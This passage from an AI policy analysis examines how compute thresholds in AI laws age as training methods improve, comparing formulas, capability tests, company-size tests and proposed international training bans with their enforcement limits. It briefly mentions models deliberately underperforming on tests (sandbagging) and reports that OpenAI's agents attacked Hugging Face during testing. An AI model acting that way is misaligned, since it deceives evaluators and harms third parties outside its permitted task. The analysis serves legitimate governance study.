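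The FRONTIER Act, which Congress is considering, is more restrictive. It would let officials raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Developers just below the threshold would know that officials could not bring them under the law by changing the number. But if training methods keep improving, the capability the threshold originally marked will take less compute to reach, and lowering the threshold to match would require another act of Congress.

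### Dividing the number by a formula

With a formula, no one has to decide on a new number each year. The number would fall as a fixed-capability threshold does, but using an efficiency factor f that lawmakers assume in advance.

At an assumed rate of 3x a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall after two years to 1.1 × 10^25, slightly above the current European threshold. At 6x a year, it would fall to 2.8 × 10^24, low enough to cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24. The choice of rate would therefore decide whether such models are covered, and it would be hard to settle because both rates come from serious research on language models.

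If the true rate is g, the threshold after t years is (g / f)^t times the right figure. The threshold is too high if this factor is above 1, so it misses models it should catch, and too low if the factor is below 1. The table shows the error after two years.

| True rate g | Number stays fixed | Number falls 3x a year | Number falls 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x too high | 2.3x too low | 9x too low |
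| 3x | 9x too high | Correct | 4x too low |
| 6x | 36x too high | 4x too high | Correct |
| 10x | 100x too high | 11x too high | 2.8x too high |

So a formula can be badly wrong and still be more accurate than a fixed number. If a threshold ten times too high is just as bad as one ten times too low, the formula does better whenever f is less than g squared. A 3x formula beats a fixed number if methods really improve by more than about 1.7x a year. All the central estimates for language models in the earlier comparison are above that, although Patel and Han's small-model experiment gave only 1.57x. A 6x formula beats a fixed number only if the true rate is above about 2.4x.

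The two kinds of error aren't equally serious, though. A number that is too low creates unnecessary work, while one that is too high may leave a dangerous model unexamined. Lawmakers could reasonably choose a faster rate for a simple notification than for an expensive duty. If they are unsure between 3x and 6x, 3x is safer for a rule that could stop a company from releasing a model.

A formula also needs a lower limit or an end date. If it divides the threshold by 3 each year, the threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^23 in 6.3 years, or in 3.9 years if it divides by 6. Hundreds of models were already above 10^23 in 2025, many of them far from the frontier. The savings from some new designs also seem to shrink in small training runs, so a rate measured on large models could push the threshold much too low.

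Officials could periodically correct the formula by checking it against a reference model. They would choose a model whose training compute is known, test it on a fixed set of tasks, and look for the smallest training run that has since matched its results. This would correct both the threshold's current level and its future rate of decline. They would need tasks that developers hadn't trained for, and a way to account for distilled models, whose own training compute can be misleadingly low. Both are difficult, but solving these problems every two or three years is much more realistic than measuring algorithmic progress precisely every year.

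### Following the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold doesn't need an estimate of algorithmic progress. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different thresholds would capture. One such threshold covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

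This would keep the regulator's workload much steadier than a fixed number would. Over four years, 14 to 16 models a year would add up to about 60, whereas Kumar and Manning expect more than 100 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising each year.

The rule depends on knowing the compute of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Claude Mythos took 10^27 FLOP, as one outside estimate suggests, the threshold would be 10^26. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the first threshold but below the second. A regulator could require developers to report their totals in confidence, but anyone could then work out the largest total by multiplying the published threshold by ten. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact total but still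 reveal its approximate size.

Under such a rule, one company's decision also changes the law for everyone else. If a developer completed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and rivals whose models fell below it would lose their duties. That run would cost about $3.5 billion at Heim and Koessler's chip-rental prices, so no one is likely to do it just to weaken the rules, but it could easily happen in the ordinary course of business. The rivals' models would still be just as capable as before.

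The worst case for this design is a large but inefficient run, which could raise the threshold above a smaller run that produced a better model. A threshold based on "the largest run to date" would never fall, even if the whole industry moved to smaller runs. Basing it on the largest run of the previous two years would solve that part of the problem.

### Effective compute in a legal rule

A law could also set its threshold in effective compute, which adjusts each model's training compute for the efficiency of the methods used. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with methods six times as efficient as those of the reference date would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In principle, a threshold in these units could stay the same for years while the number of actual operations it allowed kept falling.

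Leading developers have used effective compute in their own safety policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new safety tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

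One way to calculate it starts with a series of models of different sizes, all trained with the same reference method:

1. The developer plots each model's loss against its training compute and draws a curve through the points.
2. It measures the new model's loss on the same text.
3. It reads from the curve how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach that loss.

Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a small error in measuring the loss has a large effect on the answer in step 3. With the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues, a 1 per cent error in the loss changes that answer by about 22 per cent.

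A developer near the threshold could also choose the test text that gave the most convenient result. Loss misses much of what post-training adds, and replacing it with benchmark scores would bring back the problem of developers tuning models to the test.

These weaknesses matter less inside a company. A developer that retests after a fourfold increase compares its new model with its own earlier one, using its own methods and data. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the tests happen somewhat early or late. A law would need one scale for every developer, with a reference method they could all reproduce. Nobody has shown that such a scale would rank models from different companies reliably enough for legal use.

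Outsiders can do little to check a company's figures. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, the commenter Vladimir Nesov tried to infer Anthropic's gains from a graph of model losses the company had published. He guessed that new pre-training methods in 2026 had increased effective compute about threefold, so that a model that previously needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^26. He had earlier guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the company's disclosure led him to lower that estimate. The same discussion reports a clarification that Anthropic's totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, which removes one of the main doubts about its claim. But the reference curve needed to calculate the efficiency gain remains private.

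### Certainty and accuracy

A developer needs to know its legal position before it commits money and chips to a training run. With a fixed threshold or a published formula, it can look up next year's number today. A frontier-relative threshold, however, can change while a run is under way, and effective compute is uncertain until the developer can measure the model's performance. Officials with a general power to amend the threshold can also create uncertainty unless they announce changes well in advance.

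Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by applying the threshold in force on the day training begins. A company might then start a run in late December to avoid a reduction in January. If the threshold falls by a factor of three each year, the company would gain at most a threshold three times as high. Lawmakers would also have to limit how long the old threshold applies if the company keeps training the same model, since otherwise it could build on one old run for years.

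Adjusting the number more often than once a year would gain little. A rate of 3x a year is about 10 per cent a month, well within the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts in developers' estimates. A yearly threefold cut would exceed that error, and companies could still plan around it.

Existing models need separate treatment. If the European threshold fell to 3 × 10^24, it would cover DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model whose weights people have already downloaded. New security duties would do little to protect weights that anyone can copy. It would make more sense to apply a lower threshold only to training that starts after the change, and to let officials designate an older model if they find a specific danger.

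For light duties such as notification, a scheduled yearly reduction is better than waiting for officials to act, provided they can pause or change it by publishing their reasons. The threshold would then fall even if officials did nothing. An incorrect rate could do more damage when duties are expensive, so there is a stronger case for keeping the number fixed between reviews. The European Commission could probably adopt such a schedule under its existing powers, though a court might have to decide whether Article 51(3) allows automatic changes. California would need a new statute, and the FRONTIER Act in its current form would rule out a scheduled reduction.

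## Would a test of capability or of company size work better?

A capability test would stay meaningful longer than a FLOP count as training methods improve, but nobody can run one until the model exists. A company-size test is easy to apply and identifies the leading developers well, but it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are. Critics of compute thresholds have suggested both as replacements. Defenders would keep compute as a first filter and follow it with a better test.

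### Hooker's case against compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the European and American thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She first disputes the claim that more compute makes a better model, because large models no longer reliably beat small ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the daily best score among models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. She attributes these gains to better data, fine-tuning and training on the outputs of stronger models.

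This evidence is weaker than it looks, because she compares parameters rather than training compute. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 280-billion-parameter Gopher took. A small model may therefore beat a large one because it was trained on far more text. Comparisons between models of known compute, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, support her point better.

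Hooker also objects to what the compute count leaves out. Two models with the same training compute fall into the same legal class even if only one has had safety training. Retrieval systems, which let a model look things up, and longer context windows, which let it take in more text at once, add little or no training compute. Yet a user could use either to give a model sensitive biological data. Many products also chain several models together, and in 2024 no rule specified whether to add up their compute. The European Commission's guidelines have since settled some counting questions, such as how to treat merged models.

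Hooker uses the biological threshold in President Biden's executive order to show how easily a developer could avoid a compute threshold. It covered models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data just under half of the total and face the much higher general threshold instead. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological threshold sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that models of its kind were much riskier than earlier ones.

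Her most serious objection is that a threshold depends on knowing roughly how much compute brings a dangerous ability, and this is hard to predict. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but they have a poor record of predicting particular abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some skills are exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. But Hooker found no scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. The Commission's explanation is that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of 2023, which does not establish how dangerous those models were.

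Hooker argues that fixed limits suit quantities that hardly change, such as birth weight or the blood alcohol level at which driving becomes unsafe. Governments often use relative limits for quantities that do change. The EU, for instance, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median. Hooker would likewise examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures.

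Examining the top-ranked 5 to 10 percent of models each year would guarantee that regulators always had some current models to examine. But the number would depend on which models were ranked. If a register listed 400 new models a year, the rule would cover 20 to 40. If it listed every fine-tuned version on Hugging Face, the rule might cover thousands. A fixed percentage also doesn't adjust to the number of dangerous models. If 60 of the 400 models could help an attacker, at least 20 of them would go unexamined.

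### Ball's argument from incentives

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a more economic argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Compute is a cost that businesses try to cut. American banking law puts heavier rules on banks that hold more capital, which distorts some decisions, but companies generally still want to grow. An AI developer that reduces its training compute, by contrast, saves money and may also escape regulation.

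Ball writes that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls have to economise on compute because they can't get enough chips, while the largest companies do so because even a tiny gain in efficiency can save them millions of dollars. He also mentions a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges existing open models into a better one. The method needs very little compute because it doesn't train a model from scratch.

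He is right about the direction of the incentive, but the law probably adds little to it. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in chip rental on Heim and Koessler's figures, so developers already have a strong reason to economise. The law's added incentive matters most to a company planning a run slightly above the threshold, which could shrink the run to fall below it.

Ball expected both rising and fixed thresholds to fail. If officials kept raising the threshold to match the frontier, the law would cover only the largest companies. He thought these companies already took testing seriously, and that smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If officials left the threshold at 10^26, cheaper computing would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight.

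The second outcome hasn't happened. Few known models exceed 10^26, and the more pressing complaint in 2026 is that the threshold misses some of the best models. Ball's confidence in the largest companies also looks dated, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. His point about smaller developers has held up better. He would still have allowed reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute, but otherwise relied on existing law, voluntary technical standards and guidance on testing.

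### What a first filter can fix

Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker raises relevant problems, but argue that she misjudges the purpose of a compute threshold. They think a crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger duties that are easy to meet, while more burdensome duties should depend on a precise measure that takes more work. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results would determine which precautions it had to take.

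Other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates thoroughly only if it does. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society, without presuming that any particular platform is harmful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes the compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and adds that it needs a mechanism for updating.

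When a compute threshold decides which models get tested, testing can clear harmless models that the threshold caught, but it can't find dangerous ones that the threshold missed. Suppose that 100 models appear in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. The threshold catches 30 models, including 7 of the dangerous ones. Good testing can clear the 23 harmless models and identify the 7 dangerous ones, but the other 3 are never tested.

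The reply answers Hooker's complaint that equal compute doesn't mean equal risk, but only if both models are above the threshold. Testers will then notice that one has had safety training and the other hasn't. The reply doesn't answer her complaint that nobody can predict where danger begins, or Ball's that efficient developers drop below the threshold. Each year, algorithmic progress moves more of the dangerous models below the threshold, where nobody examines them.

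Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives a reason to doubt this. The compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If that growth continued and the training stayed as productive, a total that combined reasoning training with pre-training would become a steadily worse indicator of capability.

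The filter can also pass too many models to the next stage. Kumar and Manning accept the case for using a filter but warn that a fixed threshold catches more models each year, at an accelerating pace, which could strain the officials who have to examine them. The reply also fits some laws better than others. The EU has a second stage, because a developer above 10^25 FLOP can show that its model is an exception. The three American state laws attach their duties directly to the FLOP count and the company's revenue.

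### Testing what the model can do

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other ways to sort models, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users and number of parameters. Benchmark scores are the closest of these to what lawmakers care about. A law covering every model that can find and exploit serious flaws in software would apply whether the developer used 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

Capability is hard to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes much the same problems as Heim and Koessler. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and test questions leak into training data. Researchers use at least three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. Testers can show that a model has an ability but struggle to show that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. A developer could also make its model underperform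 on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a deceptive model might do so by itself. Above all, testing comes too late for duties that should begin before training.

#### The classified benchmark

The Trump administration chose a capability test in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the president signed on 2 June. The order's opening policy statement, in the Federal Register copy, is about working with companies to protect information systems, and its test accordingly covers only one kind of danger, the ability to attack computers. It works as follows:

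1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* gives the deadline as 60 days, or about 1 August.
2. The NSA sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and the National Cyber Director.
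3. Developers who volunteer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

Better training methods don't weaken this threshold, and keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train for the test or fail it deliberately. But secrecy also prevents companies from knowing beforehand whether their models will qualify, and outsiders from judging whether the cut-off is sensible. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) writes that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures in isolation, but she sees gaps in the order's transparency and accountability. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian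 think tank, worries that the government's role in choosing the trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

The test has two larger gaps. A model good at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the order rules out mandatory licensing or approval, so a developer whose model does qualify can decline to take part. The test is a useful trial of a capability threshold, but it is not yet a substitute for a legal duty.

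#### The European power to designate

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider before it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have it
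- the number of registered end users.

This lets officials cover a model like DeepSeek-V3 without lowering the threshold for everyone. But the first three items become outdated just as a FLOP threshold does, because better methods get more out of each parameter and each operation. The user counts measure how far a model's failures would spread, not how dangerous its abilities are, and nobody knows them before release. Heim and Koessler also note that the Act doesn't define "equivalent". Each designation needs its own justification, so the power works better for a few conspicuous models than for a steady stream of them.

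#### One score from many tests

A law could cover every model that scores above a chosen level on a composite index, which would avoid relying on a single benchmark. Hooker suggests a basket of measures that can change as governments' concerns change. Heim and Koessler imagine that a standard basket of benchmarks could one day support an AI equivalent of GDP per capita. The closest existing index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks.

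On Anthropic's in-house version of that index, a cut-off at 140 would cover o3 and leave out the larger but less capable GPT-4.5, as a capability test should. But because the index is an average, the cut-off could miss a model that is excellent at virology and weak at most other subjects, or cover one that does well only at harmless tasks. The index also needs new benchmarks as models master the old ones, and each addition can shift earlier scores a little. A law would therefore have to specify one edition of the index or let a named body maintain it.

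### Comparing a model with the best of its day

A relative test measures only how close a model is to the leaders. The AI Act already contains one, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret this standard as one that changes over time, because a definition tied to the models of 2023 or 2024 would have given a date. If they are right, the Act uses a fixed amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP, as evidence that a model meets a changing standard.

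An auditing proposal from January 2026 would cover models within a year of the state of the art. Suppose the best model a year ago scored 140 on some index and the best today scores 155. The cut-off today would be 140, so a new model that scores 145 would be covered. A year from now the cut-off would be 155, and an identical new model would not be covered.

A regulator can apply this rule without estimating algorithmic progress, and it catches efficient models as readily as wasteful ones. It would include any developer that closely follows the leaders, however much training compute it uses. But the regulator needs comparable scores for the leading models, including any that their developers use internally before release.

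The rule has the same weakness as a threshold tied to the largest training run, because a model can drop out of scope without becoming less dangerous. How much this matters depends on how quickly other developers catch up with the leader. By the earlier formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget takes about 1.6 years to match a given capability if methods improve 3x a year, so its model would arrive too late to be covered. If methods improve 10x a year, it takes about 0.9 years, and its model would be covered. A developer with a hundredth of the budget would not be covered at either rate. The rule therefore suits duties meant to give early warning of new abilities, but does much less to contain an ability that becomes dangerous once many people have it.

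### Regulating the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for regulating the developer rather than the model. One advantage is that a company's security, staff and testing habits affect all of its models, including those it uses only internally, so one set of duties can cover them together. Another is that a company-wide trigger would also reach large developers whose models all stay below the states' compute threshold.

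Company size is also harder to reduce on purpose, since few companies would give up revenue to avoid an audit. And regulators can use research spending to identify the leading companies even when their training runs shrink, as seems to have happened at OpenAI with GPT-5.

Lawmakers have so far used company size mostly to exempt smaller companies. A California State Assembly committee added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A purely company-based rule would instead cover any developer that is large enough.

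Critics of a company-size test object that the danger comes from models. In comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI wrote that foundation models need separate treatment because of the characteristics of the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". One company might sell a modest customer-service model to millions of people, while another with the same revenue trains systems that can find flaws in operating systems. Under a company-size test, a small company that distils a leading model, or a group that adapts a strong open one, would have no duties.

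Algorithmic progress makes this last problem worse, and a spending test becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold because chips get cheaper too. If methods improve 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in three years, while the price of that capability falls more than 70-fold. A company that once had to spend $1 billion a year to build a dangerous model would later need a small fraction of that. A spending test therefore identifies the leading companies well but is likely to miss others that can build something dangerous.

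### Combining tests

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, criticized standards based on FLOP, and Shavit defended them as a protection for smaller models. The defence is strongest against using a capability test alone. A university group would then have to test every model it trained to find out whether the law applied, and it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. With a compute threshold, the group would know before training whether the law applied. Many objections to FLOP are about relying on it to find dangerous models. Using it to exempt models that are almost certainly harmless is less demanding, though the exempt models also become more capable each year.

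*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts American bills, which often combine a compute threshold with a cost or revenue test, with the EU's rules, which set a lower compute threshold and allow smaller models to be designated. Better training methods affect the two approaches differently, because the American bills usually apply only when every test is met, while the EU's rules apply when any one is.

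Lawmakers dropped a capability test from California's SB 1047 and added a $100 million cost test before the bill was vetoed. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, the bill first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or any model with abilities similar to what that much compute would have produced in 2024. The second criterion amounted to an effective compute threshold with 2024 as the reference year. It would have kept its meaning as methods improved, but it would have been very hard to apply, because no model known in 2024 had used 10^26 FLOP and nobody knew which abilities to look for.

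When a law joins two tests with "and", a model that fails either one is exempt, so the rule weakens as soon as one test does. If the law uses "or" instead, a sound test can still cover models that an outdated one misses.

| Combination | What ages as methods improve | What holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue (the three state laws) | The 10^26 figure | Revenue, as a sign of a large company |
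| Compute and training cost (SB 1047 as amended) | Both parts | Nothing |
| Compute or equivalent capability (SB 1047 at first) | The 10^26 figure | The capability part, if anyone can measure it |
| Compute or official designation (EU) | The 10^25 figure, and criteria such as parameters | The Commission's judgement of capability, if it uses the power |
| Compute, then capability tests (Heim and Koessler) | The compute filter | The tests, until models outgrow them |

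Heim and Koessler also suggest pairing compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. User numbers don't depend on training efficiency, but they are available only after a model's release. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends pairing compute thresholds with other tools, and thinks it critical that a capable body regularly updates which models a policy covers.

The most durable combination would probably rely mainly on a capability test and use compute only to set a low floor, below which no developer has to run the test. The floor would become outdated like any other compute threshold, but setting it very low would delay this. Suppose it starts at a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. Developers could reach that capability from below the floor in about four years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, or in two years if it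 improves 10x a year.

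## Can a limit on training survive continued algorithmic progress?

A limit on training would probably last only a few years unless research on algorithms slows down as well. Some researchers want governments to agree to ban training above a certain amount of compute. The limit would have to keep falling as methods improve, and it would eventually reach amounts of compute that people can use without inspectors noticing. If methods improve 3x a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would come within reach of 16 AI chips in about a year and a half.

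A badly chosen threshold does more harm in a ban than in a reporting rule. If it is too low, developers lose useful models rather than just having to file a report, and if it is too high, someone may train a dangerous model that can never be fully removed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. The proposals therefore try to stop dangerous models from being trained rather than contain them afterwards.

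### The numbers on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which specify limits. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. The other three are in a 2025 plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) by Anthony Aguirre.

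| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
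| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand because the bans have different aims. No developer has confirmed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so a ban at that level would mainly stop runs from growing further. Developers could still build steadily better models below the limit. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would prohibit training runs of a size that many companies have already completed, including the one that produced DeepSeek-V3.

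### The draft treaty from MIRI

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Its rules for training depend on the size of the run:

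- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

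People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them have public weights, so a ban on using them would be hopeless.

Enforcing this would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

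Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with current algorithms, and because the limit leaves some margin for better algorithms.

Under the agreement, a technical body would test models trained in the monitored range to see how much capability each amount of compute now produces, rather than lowering the limits by a formula. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director could change the limits at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

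This is much faster than any procedure in current law. At 3x a year, methods improve by only about 9 per cent in 30 days. A bigger weakness than this delay is that either government can veto a reduction, and would have a reason to if it thought the lower limit would hurt its own companies more. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that an international agency agree the limits with the signatory countries, where they would then take legal force. That would also avoid a new treaty for every change, but the countries would still have to agree.

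### How far the limit can fall

A ban works only if someone can detect violations. Shavit noted in 2023 that this puts a lower bound on any enforceable limit, which is the largest run that unmonitored hardware can carry out. Under the MIRI draft, that hardware is a cluster of 16 H100s. Each performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so the cluster can perform

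16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. Call this amount F. If a capability needs C0 today and methods improve by a factor of g each year, it comes within reach of the cluster after

t = ln(C0 / F) / ln g

years. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today has to become five times cheaper, which takes about 1.5 years at 3x a year and 0.9 years at 6x.

| Compute the capability needs today | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
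|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |

The run would then take another year. Governments could lower the legal limit to 10^23 in the meantime, but this would not stop someone already training in secret.

The first row is less alarming because models at about that level are already public. The second row matters more if danger begins around 10^25, the threshold in Anthropic's proposed framework. Even then, a limit starting at 10^24 would hold for only two to four years, far short of decades.

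These times could be too long or too short. Scher and colleagues assume that the 16 chips use an 8-bit number format, which doubles their speed, and run at half of that higher speed. The cluster would then take two years rather than five to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the 1.5 years in the table would shrink to about 0.6. Distillation could shorten the times further, since people could still train on the outputs of existing models. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some new methods save less compute in small runs. If so, small clusters would catch up more slowly than the formula predicts.

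Governments could also lower the bound by monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next step. If g is 3, halving the permitted cluster gains about 0.6 years, and cutting it from 16 chips to one gains 2.5 years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

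### Hidden clusters

The calculation assumes that inspectors know about every cluster of more than 16 chips, but they probably would not. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities with around 10,000 H100s, but detection gets much worse below that size.

Small data centres are hard to spot because they look like other buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building in satellite images. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

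A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at the same 40 per cent utilisation, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month and 1.3 × 10^25 in a year. The lowest limit that could be enforced against a government willing to cheat may therefore already be above the one in the MIRI draft. Better algorithms would make enforcement harder by letting smaller and less visible clusters do the same work.

Chips can also be found without satellites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only around a million unaccounted for. Sales records and whistleblowers might reveal some of those. The figure of 10,000 chips is also based on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may well do better. New chips are easier to follow than old ones because very few factories can make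 them.

Developers might also train one model across many small clusters connected over the internet. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, but admits that a skilled adversary might evade detection.

### Would a compute limit slow the research too?

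If researchers needed huge computers to discover better algorithms, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the limit would stay effective for longer. There is some reason to expect this, since Sastry and colleagues note that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test their ideas.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute algorithmic discoveries had taken. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

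Many of the experiments used very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring. Sixteen H100s could repeat all of that paper's experiments in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so testing them took almost no computation, though some required a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training over many chips used hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

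Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been able to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

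The study leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they might have needed less than these amounts. The study covers only pre-training and only open models, and the innovations inside OpenAI or Anthropic may have needed far more compute.

Among algorithmic innovations that needed significant computation, the total used grew about 2.5x a year (95 per cent interval 1.9x to 3.4x). If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might start to slow research. The growth may partly reflect the computation researchers had available rather than what they needed.

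A cap on training compute could even encourage the kind of algorithmic progress that would undermine it fastest. Barnett thinks scarce compute might push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and work best in small models.

### Restricting the research itself

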